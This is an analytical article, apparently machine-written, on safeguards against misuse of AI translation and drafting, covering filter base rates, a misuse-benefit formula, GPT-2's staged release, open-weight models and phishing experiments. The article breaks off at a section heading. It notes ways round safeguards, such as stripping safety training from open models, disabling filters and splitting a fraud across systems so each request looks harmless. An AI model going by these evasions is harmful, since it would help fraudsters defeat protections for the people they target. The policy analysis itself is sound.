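# Safeguards against the misuse of ordinary AI language abilities: translation, drafting and summarising

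## Why ordinary language abilities cannot be withheld, and where misuse can still be stopped

AI language models translate, draft and summarise text. Nearly every honest user needs these abilities, and so do fraudsters who write to victims abroad, propagandists who run fake accounts and police forces that read through dissidents' posts. Safeguards are the rules, limits, checks and filters that AI companies, governments, banks and online platforms use to try to reduce the harm without taking the abilities away from everyone else.

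A user might ask for a Portuguese translation of a short, polite English message that says a payment is waiting and asks the customer to confirm it by the end of the day. The user could be a clerk at the customer's bank or a fraudster whose sender address looks like the bank's. The words are identical in both cases, so a filter that uses only the text must flag both requests or neither. It can never catch a larger share of the fraudulent requests than it blocks of the legitimate ones. A more sophisticated filter would do no better, because the text doesn't include who is asking or why.

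Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, saw the same problem in spear phishing, which uses fraudulent messages tailored to one recipient. These messages are hard to tell from marketing emails, so a model that would not write them could get noticeably worse at marketing emails too. They define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. They concede that people disagree about what counts as harmful, though few would dispute that fraud does.

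Translation, drafting and summarising are mundane capabilities, meaning ordinary AI abilities that are central to legitimate use but also useful to wrongdoers. Uplift is how much more a wrongdoer achieves with the AI than without it, in speed, scale or quality. It depends on what else the wrongdoer could use. A fraudster who knows no Portuguese gains a great deal from an AI translation if the alternative is a phrasebook, but almost nothing if it is another free translation program. The provider, the company that runs an AI model and gives users access to it, controls its own model but none of the alternatives.

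Withholding makes more sense for abilities that few honest users need. Anderljung and Hazell describe how, in 2021, two researchers used MegaSyn, a program that proposes new drug molecules, and reversed its usual penalty for toxic ones. Within hours, the program had produced a list of over 40,000 toxins on a 2015 MacBook, some predicted to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX. A provider of such a program could block outputs above some level of toxicity and let the few researchers who work on countermeasures apply for an exception, with little effect on ordinary drug discovery. DeepNude, an app that removed the clothes from pictures of people, had hardly any legitimate use. Blocking polite messages about payments, however, would affect banks, shops, landlords and charities. Anderljung and Hazell also offer a formula for this kind of burden.

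How many honest people a filter wrongly flags depends on the base rate, which is the share of all requests or accounts that are misuse before any filter acts. Suppose that one payment message in 10,000 is fraudulent, and that the wording does contain some clue, so that a filter catches 95% of fraudulent requests and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Out of a million requests, it catches 95 of the 100 frauds but also produces 49,995 false positives, which are legitimate requests or accounts wrongly treated as misuse. Only about one flagged request in 530 is fraud. The figures are invented, but any filter with an error rate of a few per cent will flag mostly legitimate requests when misuse is rare.

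### The attempt to hold back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that it tried to withhold because it feared misuse. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 wrote coherent paragraphs. It could also translate, summarise and answer questions without being trained for those tasks, though well below the level of specialised systems. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, spam and phishing. It also listed uses OpenAI hoped for, including writing assistants and translation, which rely on the same ability as the misuses.

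OpenAI released a small version immediately and larger ones in May, August and November, so that it could study the effects of each before releasing the next. In its February announcement, it acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It aimed only to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion.

Some later findings gave reason to worry. In August OpenAI reported a Cornell University study in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had helped select the samples, however, as a propagandist would. OpenAI also estimated that a detector of machine-written text would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time to be usable, but by November its own detector reached about 95%. Meanwhile, an extremism research centre at the Middlebury Institute had shown that further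 training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies.

By August, however, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling rebuilt it for about $50,000 of cloud computing and published the result. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that a strategy of delay relies on the model being hard to reproduce, and that this one was not. They also thought release would help defenders, since large language models were then the best tools for spotting generated text. People were still downloading the web text the students had collected for the project close to 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

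When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", which is hard to interpret. A lack of fluent text may never have held wrongdoers back, or GPT-2 may still have been too erratic to be useful to them; OpenAI expected more misuse once such models became more reliable. There may also have been misuse that nobody was in a position to notice. In the same year, a Harvard student used GPT-2 to submit 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and according to Anderljung and Hazell, officials took them seriously until the student owned up. The delay in releasing the full model held back people of modest means for about half a year, and people now use ChatGPT for the kind of fluent writing that OpenAI had withheld.

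### Open-weight models as substitutes

People can now get out of a provider's reach without rebuilding a model. The developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own or rented computers. Most safeguards then become optional. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the time of GPT-4, Clifford noted that users could often disable filters by changing a few lines of code, that one study had undone the safety training of Meta's Llama models for under $200, and that after release nobody could reliably oversee what users did. Guardrails could still be removed in August 2026, when Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* made the same point.

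The best closed models, which users can reach only through a provider, remain ahead of open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. It also found that several flagship open releases since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind on the day they appeared. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag in the first months of 2026 at four months. The lag is longer in hacking, at six to seven months according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which has some value because defenders can use the time to repair their software.

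A gap of a few months between models makes almost no difference for translating a payment message, because models passed the necessary standard some time ago. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found the gap in tasks that take eight to twelve hours; on anything shorter, "either model does the job". Translating three sentences takes a person a few minutes. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) provides more direct evidence, comparing dozens of systems on a scale from 0 to 100. Hy-MT3-7B, one of Tencent's downloadable models, is small enough to run on a good laptop.

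| Model | Access | English paired with 31 other languages, Tencent's metric | Same texts, second metric | English paired with 64 less-resourced languages, Tencent's metric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | closed | 95.2 | 91.8 | 93.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 95.1 | 93.2 | 95.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open-weight | 95.8 | 92.5 | 94.8 |
| Hy-MT3-7B | open-weight | 93.6 | 90.7 | 90.4 |
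| Microsoft Translator | commercial service | 89.1 | 87.5 | 79.4 |

Tencent has an interest in these results, and AI models did the scoring for both metrics. But the two metrics used different judges, and their results differ mainly in which large model ranks first. On both, the laptop-sized model scores within about three points of the best closed model for common languages and ahead of an established commercial translator. It falls well behind on long Chinese and English texts full of specialist knowledge, where it scored 83.9 to GPT-6.1 Sol's 93.3, but a request to confirm a payment is neither long nor specialised.

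The case is less direct for drafting. It rests on Mozilla's finding about short tasks and on how little capability drafting seems to require. Cornell's readers rated GPT-2, a far weaker model than any in the table, almost as highly as the New York Times.

A fraudster whom one provider turns away can therefore move to another account, model or method, which is called displacement. Moving takes some effort, and many wrongdoers evidently stay with the commercial services, since AI companies keep catching them there. Still, a refusal denies a determined fraudster only the advantage of the provider's model over the next best one, which for this message is a few percentage points.

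### Where the payment fraud can still fail

A translated message does not move money by itself. A safeguard can act at any step of what Anderljung and Hazell call the misuse chain, which runs from obtaining an ability, to misusing it, to the harm, to the response.

The fraudster first needs a model that translates, through an account or a download. They also need things that no language model supplies, such as a list of the bank's customers, a convincing sender address and an account to receive the money. Anderljung and Hazell count these other inputs as part of the same step, and some of them are easier to control than the AI. The misuse occurs when the fraudster has the message translated and sends it to, say, 20,000 people. It causes harm only if the message gets past the spam filter, a customer believes it and the bank lets the payment through. Afterwards, the customer complains, the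 bank tries to recover the money, the police may investigate, and the provider may close the fraudster's account. Rules about who bears the loss also matter. For example, US law limits what cardholders owe for unauthorised charges, which gives financial institutions a reason to invest in security before the next fraud.

Four kinds of safeguard act along this chain. A use-case restriction forbids a purpose, such as fraud or covert surveillance, but leaves the ability itself available. It applies when the user accepts the provider's terms or signs a contract, and again at the response stage, when a company or a court enforces it. Only this safeguard uses what the user has declared about who they are and what the text is for. A fraudster will lie about both, but the lie gives the provider grounds to act later.

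Friction is a charge, delay, limit or identity check that makes an action slower or more expensive without forbidding it. The provider can add it to the model, and an email service or a bank can add it at a later stage. Friction shows what a user is willing to pay, wait for or prove, which the wording of a request does not. A small charge per message barely affects a clerk who writes to one customer, but it adds up for a fraudster who sends 20,000 messages. It would add up just as much for a bank sending an honest notice to 20,000 customers.

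In monitoring, the provider examines activity across messages and accounts to find and ban misusers. It acts mainly at the step of misuse. Only the provider has the history around a request. The clerk's account might hold a week of ordinary bank correspondence, while the fraudster's might hold the same message under the names of eleven banks. Anderljung and Hazell had doubts about blocking phishing text, but they thought providers could usefully log suspicious requests and investigate users who kept making them. The provider has no such log when someone runs a downloaded model.

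A downstream defence is a protection applied where the output is used, such as a spam filter, a login check, a bank control or the removal of fake accounts. Its operator knows details such as where the message really came from, where its link leads and which account will receive the money. The defence works just as well no matter which model or person did the translation.

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer the later steps because more facts are available there, so a safeguard is less likely to affect honest users. However, acting later leaves less time to prevent the damage. They accept early restrictions where the harm is very large and later defences are weak, as with nerve agents. A bank can often stop or refund a payment, which favours waiting. Covert surveillance is harder to stop late, because a police force that has a model summarise the posts of exiles reads the summaries itself,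 with no inbox or bank between the output and the harm. Prevention therefore depends mostly on rules, friction and monitoring, much of which can be avoided by using a downloaded model.

Researchers have studied each of the four safeguards mainly through a different kind of evidence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts the evidence on misuse into three stages: whether a system can do the harmful thing, how well it does it, and whether anyone uses it that way in practice. Experiments mostly address the first two stages, and also test filters. The evidence on use-case restrictions consists of policies, contracts and court cases, while the evidence on friction is largely before-and-after comparisons. Outsiders know about monitoring chiefly from the AI companies' own case reports. Some of these grade propaganda campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how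 far an influence operation spread beyond its own accounts. Downstream defences have the most field measurements. The four cannot be ranked simply, because a count of banned accounts and a fall in successful logins by thieves measure different things.

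## Arguments about when restricting an ability is worth the cost

A filter that stops some fraudsters but also blocks some honest clerks may still be worth having, depending on how many of each it stops, how much harm the fraudsters would have done and how much the clerks lose. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as a product of two ratios, so anyone who has the numbers can calculate whether a restriction does more good than harm.

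### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

The Value Ratio compares all the misuse of a system with all its honest use:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

At a ratio of 1, the harm equals the benefit. DeepNude would be far above 1, and a translation program presumably far below it. Both the harm and the benefit include effects on other people. On the harm side, Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that internet users would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it, which would make email less useful for everyone. On the benefit side, a restriction that shuts academics out of the leading models leaves fewer people able to scrutinise them.

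The Targetedness Ratio measures how well a restriction singles out misuse:

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of honest uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

The effect is the part of the harm or value that disappears when the restriction blocks someone. A refusal prevents all of the harm if a fraudster gives up, but almost none of it if they get the same text from another model a minute later. Likewise, an honest clerk who can use another translation program loses only a minute.

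Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm the restriction prevents divided by the value honest users lose. A product above 1 is therefore an argument for the restriction.

In their prose, Anderljung and Hazell invert their formula for the Targetedness Ratio, defining it as the percentage decrease in the value of use divided by the percentage decrease in harm. Under that definition, a good filter would score low, and multiplying the score by the Value Ratio would make no sense. Elsewhere in the paper they treat a high ratio as good, so they almost certainly meant the formula.

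### A filter that is usually wrong but still worth having

Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are misuse, and each misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as an honest use does good. This could happen if an honest user values a translation at $2, while a fraudulent message goes to 20,000 people and two of them lose $1,000 each. Suppose also that the provider's filter catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of the honest requests.

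The filter flags 90 misuses and 9,999 honest uses, so fewer than 1% of its flags are right. The Value Ratio is about 0.1 and the Targetedness Ratio is 90, so their product is about 9. If one honest use is worth one unit, the filter prevents 90,000 units of harm and loses 9,999 units of value from honest uses. People who look only at the share of correct flags would reject this filter, even though it does about nine times as much good as harm.

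This assumes that every blocked wrongdoer gives up. If 95% of them succeed with another model, the filter prevents only 4,500 units of harm. Honest users still lose 9,999, so the product falls to about 0.45 and the filter does more harm than good. The filter breaks even when just under 89% of blocked wrongdoers succeed with another model.

But honest users can switch models too. If 95% of the blocked honest users also get what they need elsewhere, they lose only 500 units and the product returns to 9. Displacement weakens the case for a filter only to the extent that wrongdoers switch more successfully than honest users. They probably do, because a fraudster can set up a downloaded model once and use it for every later campaign, whereas a clerk's employer may allow only one AI service. Even if both groups switch equally well, the net gain shrinks from about 80,000 units to 4,000. The product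 also leaves out the cost of running the filter and answering complaints.

The factor of 1,000 is easiest to defend for fraud, where both benefits and harms can be measured in money. It is much harder to say how many convenient summaries would make up for the police identifying one exile from the exile's posts. People who agree on every other number could still disagree about that one, and the formula can't resolve their disagreement.

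The filter does far worse on the payment message from the previous section than in this example. Clerks and fraudsters send identical requests, so it blocks the same share of each group's. Its Targetedness Ratio is therefore 1 even if nobody switches models, and the product equals the Value Ratio, 0.1. The product is the same whether the filter blocks a few of these messages or all of them. Blocking them would be worthwhile only if the world would be better off with no translated payment messages at all.

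A detector that does well on a standard test can still raise mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested programs that look for signs that an attacker has taken over an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself. On a standard test, one detector ranked an attacked run as more suspicious than a harmless one about 88% of the time. But when only 2% of runs were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, only 0.4% of its alerts would be right. The detector also flagged 39% of the harmless runs that were hard to tell from attacks, compared with 12% of other harmless runs. If fraud filters behave the same way, their false positives will mostly affect people whose honest work resembles fraud, such as bank clerks and debt collectors.

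### Judging accounts instead of requests

The figures change greatly if the provider judges whole accounts. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 accounts belong to wrongdoers, and the provider catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 0.01% of honest accounts. It then flags 90 bad accounts and about 100 honest ones, so nearly half of its flags are right, and a small team could review all of the roughly 190 flagged accounts by hand.

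This false-positive rate is a hundred times lower than the one for requests, which is possible in principle because an account contains many requests. Suppose each account has made 20, and the provider runs the same filter over all of them but flags an account only if the filter flags at least four. If the filter's mistakes were independent of one another, the provider would flag only about four in 100,000 honest accounts, and almost every account used only for fraud.

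The filter's mistakes are not independent, though, since a clerk who writes payment reminders all day will set it off all day. Repeated checks also don't help if the wording contains no sign of fraud. The provider then has to use facts that only the account's history reveals, such as the same message going out under the names of eleven banks. A fraudster can respond by spreading the work over many accounts, so that none has much history.

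The table assumes that the ratio of harm to value is the same for accounts as for requests. One unit is the value of one honest request or, in the last two rows, one honest account.

| Case | Flags that are right | Harm prevented | Honest value lost | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter on requests, nobody switches | 0.9% | 90,000 | 9,999 | 9 |
| Same filter, 95% of blocked wrongdoers succeed elsewhere | 0.9% | 4,500 | 9,999 | 0.45 |
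| Same filter, 95% of everyone blocked succeeds elsewhere | 0.9% | 4,500 | 500 | 9 |
| Identical texts, filter blocks half of them, nobody switches | 0.01% | 50,000 | 499,950 | 0.1 |
| Judging accounts, nobody switches | 47% | 90,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Judging accounts, 95% of banned wrongdoers succeed elsewhere | 47% | 4,500 | 100 | 45 |

Judging accounts is still worthwhile even when most wrongdoers find another model, because it harms so few honest users. The harm to those few may be serious, since losing an account is worse than having one request refused. A provider can reduce this harm by acting in stages. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes an imaginary developer that first temporarily suspends a user who keeps making suspicious requests. If the requests continue, the developer warns the user and then bans the account. An honest user who triggers the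 suspension by accident loses some time but can still avoid the ban.

### Anderljung and Hazell's conditions for restricting an ability

Anderljung and Hazell give three conditions that favour restricting an ability itself over waiting to intervene at a later step. One is that defences at the later steps work poorly. Hardly anything protects a city once someone has launched a nuclear weapon at it, so governments try to control who can build one. Anderljung and Hazell explain US export controls on AI chips for China in the same way. The US government objects to some uses of the chips, such as domestic surveillance, and can do little about those uses once the chips have arrived.

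Another condition is that the harm is large. It may be large compared with the benefits, as with a program designed to strip watermarks from AI-generated images. It may also be large in absolute terms, as with new toxins. Harm on that scale justifies spending a lot on a precise restriction, even if the honest uses are worth more in total.

The remaining condition is that the restriction barely affects honest users. Anderljung and Hazell have in mind measures such as making a text traceable to the account that produced it. Honest users get the same help as before, but police with a warrant could find out who requested a fraudulent message.

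Anderljung and Hazell have become slightly more cautious about how these conditions combine. In the original paper, they joined the conditions with "and". In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, their summary for a general audience, they asked only that "some or all" of them hold. In 2025 they published a new version in *AI & Society* with Moritz von Knebel. In its abstract, they again join the conditions with "and", but claim only that restrictions are warranted "in some circumstances" when the conditions hold. They also add the screening of orders for synthetic DNA as an example of controlling something other than the AI, and keep the tradeoff, the misuse chain and the three case studies (toxins, harmful images and spear phishing).

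Blocking the payment message meets none of the conditions. Spam filters and bank controls exist at the later steps, a single fraud does limited damage that a bank can sometimes reverse, and the block would hinder honest users as much as fraudsters. Logging suspicious requests and investigating the accounts behind them is a better safeguard because it leaves most honest users alone.

They reach a similar verdict on spear phishing. Besides the burden on honest users, they expect that a motivated attacker could retrain a model to write the messages anyway. They still want providers to require an account for advanced models, so that there is a log to investigate. They also see some use in recognising AI-written text, although the OpenAI detector they cite caught only 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Even a perfect detector would not identify fraud, since honest clerks use AI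 too.

They think the most effective measures against phishing may be the ones at the inbox. An email program can check whether a sender's address closely resembles one in the recipient's contact list without working out whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Although they set out to argue that some abilities need restricting, for phishing they put most of their hope in downstream defences.

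### Whether safety is a property of the model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion about phishing from a more general claim. They argue that, with few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Developers who try to prevent misuse by changing the model alone are therefore unlikely to achieve much.

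Their main example is that "phishing emails are just regular emails". An email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. If the email is malicious, the harmful content is on the linked web page, which the attacker never has to show the model. So a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

The argument would hold even if developers one day fixed jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to break its rules. This is because a request for a persuasive email doesn't break any rules.

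Accurate summaries can also be misused. Narayanan and Kapoor point to research in which true but misleading social media posts had about 50 times the effect of false ones on vaccine hesitancy. Even a model that never produced a false statement could help a propagandist, who could have it summarise real news stories and then add misleading context by hand.

They conclude that the main defences should be where attackers use the text, such as email scanners and lists of known malicious links. They also see an advantage in closed models, because the provider can review an account's past requests. This is easier than judging requests one at a time, because there may be hundreds to draw on, a human analyst can take time over them, and sometimes a real attack has already shown what the text was for. But in 2024 they found little reliable evidence on how well providers did this, since the companies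 published so little.

Safety engineers are familiar with a version of this dispute. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts work on the general behaviour of AI models with traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that context includes the road layout, speed limit and weather.

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He agreed with many of their points but objected to ruling out a whole class of measures. He argued that changing the model sometimes makes sense, while at other times it is better to act on the surrounding system or the place where people use it, and that deciding where to intervene takes case-by-case judgement.

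The two sides are partly answering different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether the model alone determines if an output is safe, while O'Keefe asks whether changing the model is ever a good way to reduce harm. It can be, even when the model lacks the context, as an example from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay shows. They originally made an exception to their rule for sexual images made without the subject's consent, because such images seemed harmful in any context. A reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the subject consented, so it can refuse these images only by refusing all sexual images. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the correction, but added that many developers refuse all nudes and that this is a worthwhile tradeoff, unlike refusing all emails.

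This restates the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. The model lacks the same information in both cases, but the loss from refusing everyone differs. O'Keefe is right that restricting the model can be worthwhile when that loss is small enough. For the payment message the loss is very large, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion holds there.

A model could still help prevent payment fraud in two ways. First, some fraudsters reveal their purpose, for example by asking for wording that will stop customers from checking the sender's address. A model can refuse such requests and almost never affect honest users, though this only stops fraudsters who haven't learned to leave that detail out. Second, a model has more context when it does more of the work. An AI agent that collects the addresses, builds the fake bank page and sends the messages has access to the malicious part of the job. A careful fraudster would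 split these tasks between different systems and ask each for something harmless.

#### Supplying the missing context

If a model lacks context, the provider could try to obtain some. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes that providers answer certain ambiguous requests only for users with verified credentials. Someone who asks which features of viral proteins human antibodies recognise might have to show a biosafety certificate. Chat history is a poor substitute for credentials because users can make up what they write.

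Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests. Translation and drafting make up a far larger share of use, so applying the same rule to them would burden a large share of all users. These users would also have no suitable certificate to show, because landlords, charities and small shops all have good reasons to ask for payment but don't need a licence to write such messages.

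A provider could instead ask for ordinary identification, which Wybitul estimates would cost under $2 per user. An identity check might deter fraudsters who fear being traced, and it would give investigators a name, but it would not distinguish between the two identical requests because it does not show what a user intends. Wybitul also warns that linking real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks. For a dissident who uses AI to translate a statement, those risks could be worse than the fraud that the check prevents.

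Requests about hacking often reveal more than requests for ordinary language help. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers judge hacking requests by how much the answer would help attackers compared with defenders, rather than by topic alone. This works when a request includes technical details that matter more to one side than the other, but not for a message such as "Please confirm the payment by the end of the day", which has no such details.

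### Using the time before an ability spreads

Restrictions can also serve the more modest purpose of delaying wrongdoers while others prepare, as the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models.

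Toner's objection starts from the cost of training. The best model in the world gets more expensive to train every year, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls very quickly. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip within a couple of years. A government can therefore monitor the most advanced developers by watching a few huge computing centres, but to keep a particular ability out of everyone's hands, it has to watch more and more people.

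Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Governments could start by guarding enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to monitor anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its general availability an adaptation buffer. During that time, people know what wrongdoers will soon be able to do and can strengthen their defences. Society can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread a little or by forecasting the ability earlier. Toner accepts that the buffer may still be too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation more dangerous.

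Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, created a buffer of this kind in April 2026. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic decided that the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview made a broad release irresponsible. It instead gave the model to selected technology partners, under the name Project Glasswing, so that they could act before attackers did. Anthropic reported that in the first weeks it set out to scan thousands of open-source software projects for weaknesses. By convention, the software industry keeps a new weakness secret for up to 90 days to allow time for repairs.

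In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) support this approach but warn that the time it provides is easily wasted. They estimate from past trends that open-weight models are about eight months behind, and hospitals and water companies may lack the staff to use that time well. They compare this period to a pandemic lockdown, which helps only if a vaccine follows. Restricting access also has drawbacks, because most people wait longer for the benefits of a new model, outsiders cannot check the developer's claims about it, and organisations without access fall behind those that have it.

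The buffer has already run out for translating and drafting short messages. OpenAI made an early attempt to create one by releasing GPT-2 gradually over about nine months. Anyone can now download a model that does this work almost as well as the best closed models, so withholding translation would have all the drawbacks that Ee and Kraprayoon describe and gain the provider no time.

Toner's advice to strengthen defences still applies, but defenders now have to follow it while wrongdoers are already using the ability. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, give the example of the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which stopped accepting submissions in 2023, when AI-written stories flooded in, and reopened once it believed it could separate them from human work. Nobody knows how long its method will keep working. The magazine had to bear the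 cost of adapting to a technology that other companies were selling. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as a general drawback of relying on downstream defences. They think developers have a moral duty to bear part of the cost, but see no legal way to make them do so.

A buffer may still exist for more demanding combinations of ordinary abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that developers and outside testers look for early signs of systems that can carry out a whole attack, from searching a victim's social media profiles to writing the email and taking over the account. They also mention bots that can hold a long, persuasive political conversation. Each step may require only reading and writing, but a fraudster who can automate all of them no longer needs accomplices. If testers spot such a system several months before it becomes cheap, banks and social media companies can use those months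 to prepare.

### The numbers that argument cannot supply

The conclusion of the worked example depended on figures that nobody can find by reasoning, such as the base rate of misuse. If misuse were ten times rarer than assumed, at 10 requests in a million, the product for the request filter would fall from 9 to 0.9.

Even the provider could not tell these two situations apart by counting flags. The filter flags about 10,089 requests if a million contain 100 misuses, and about 10,009 if they contain 10. That difference of 80 is smaller than the chance variation in false positives, which is roughly 100 from one million requests to the next. To estimate the base rate, the provider would have to investigate a sample of requests closely enough to find out what people did with the answers. The sample would have to be large, because most samples of 1,000 requests would contain no misuse.

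The size of the uplift matters just as much, because a filter can prevent only the harm that the AI adds. If a fraudster's message would have fooled one person without AI and fools two with it, stopping the translation saves one victim rather than two. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point when they ask for estimates of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do with other models or without AI. For fraud, estimating this requires experiments that compare messages written with and without AI.

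Displacement is harder to observe. When a provider bans an account, it sees the activity stop, but not whether the person gave up, opened an account elsewhere or downloaded a model. In the example, the filter is worth having if 85% of blocked wrongdoers succeed elsewhere but not if 92% do, so a provider that knew only that "most" succeed would not know whether to use it.

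## Experiments on how much AI writing and translation help a wrongdoer

Phishing is the easiest misuse to study by experiment. Researchers can send AI-written emails to one group of people and human-written emails to a similar group, then count how many people in each group click the link. The difference in clicks shows how much AI improves each message, and the difference in cost shows how many more messages a fraudster can afford to send. Restricting the model can prevent at most the extra harm that comes from better and more numerous messages.

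### Phishing emails to university volunteers

GPT-4 was worse than skilled people at writing phishing emails in a 2024 experiment with 112 participants, reported by Heiding, Schneier and colleagues in *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models*. Up to 44% of recipients clicked on GPT-4's emails, compared with up to 79% for emails that people had designed around known psychological tricks.

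By the end of 2024 the gap seemed to have closed. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people through university flyers and mailing lists, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and assigned them at random to four groups:

| Email | Share who clicked |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary spam, adapted slightly to mention a seminar | 12% |
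| One email by human experts, offering research positions | 54% |
| Personal email by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a profile that GPT-4o compiled from the web | 54% |
| The same kind of AI email, after two researchers checked it | 56% |

These percentages correspond to three clicks in the spam group and 13 or 14 in each of the others. With groups this small, the true difference between the AI emails and the experts' email could be up to 28 percentage points in either direction. The tasks also differed, because the experts sent everyone the same text while the AI wrote a new one for each person.

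The uplift depends on what the fraudster could do without AI. A fraudster who could otherwise only have sent the spam gains about 42 percentage points, while one who already employs a good writer gains nothing per message but saves a lot of time. An AI email cost about four cents. When the researchers did the same research and writing by hand for four people, it took them about 34 minutes per person.

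*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the trial. The participants and click rates are the same, so it is not a replication.

### A much larger trial in 2026

In a tougher test, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to the 7,741 staff of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its compulsory security training. They searched the web for each email address and found public information linked to 4,010 of them. For most of these people, small downloadable models summarised the search results into a profile, chose a fake sender and wrote a personal email. For 100 others, a senior phishing researcher did the same by hand, with five minutes for research and two for writing.

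The remaining staff got one of two generic emails. One was a password message modelled on the university's earlier training exercises, and the other was an invitation to a survey, which GPT-4o had written. Czybik and colleagues also sent these to some people with public profiles, which allows a fair comparison:

| Email, sent to staff with public information | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
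| Personal, human-written | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personal, AI-written | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, AI-written | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Generic, human-written | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |

Czybik and colleagues give slightly lower totals for the last three rows, including 10.0% for the personal AI emails, because they divide by emails sent rather than emails delivered.

They also conclude that AI personalisation "almost triples" the click rate. That figure compares the personal emails with generic ones sent to all staff, including people with no public information, who clicked on the generic emails less often than the others did. Among people with public information, the personal AI emails got about 1.5 times as many clicks as the generic AI email and 2.1 times as many as the generic human one. The difference from the generic AI email is only borderline significant because so few people received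 that email. Each generic group got a single text, so the small difference between those two groups may come from the topics (a survey and a password) rather than from whether AI or a human wrote the email.

The human expert did more than twice as well as the AI, whereas Heiding and colleagues found in 2024 that AI and human experts did equally well. Two likely reasons for the difference are that this expert wrote to each person individually and that the models were small enough to run on a single graphics card. When Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles than the small models had. A warning to staff a week earlier that phishing emails might come probably lowered all the rates.

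AI was still far cheaper. Each personal email cost under three cents, so each click took about 29 cents of computing, compared with about 29 minutes of the expert's time. AI would be better value for a fraudster with thousands of addresses, but one who needs a particular person's password would do better to write the email themselves.

The personal emails came from downloaded models, so no provider could have refused the requests or noticed the account, except when GPT-4o supplied made-up examples for training one of the models. A provider's restrictions can therefore prevent only the extra clicks that its better model would bring, which the trial did not measure.

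### The Reuters test with older volunteers

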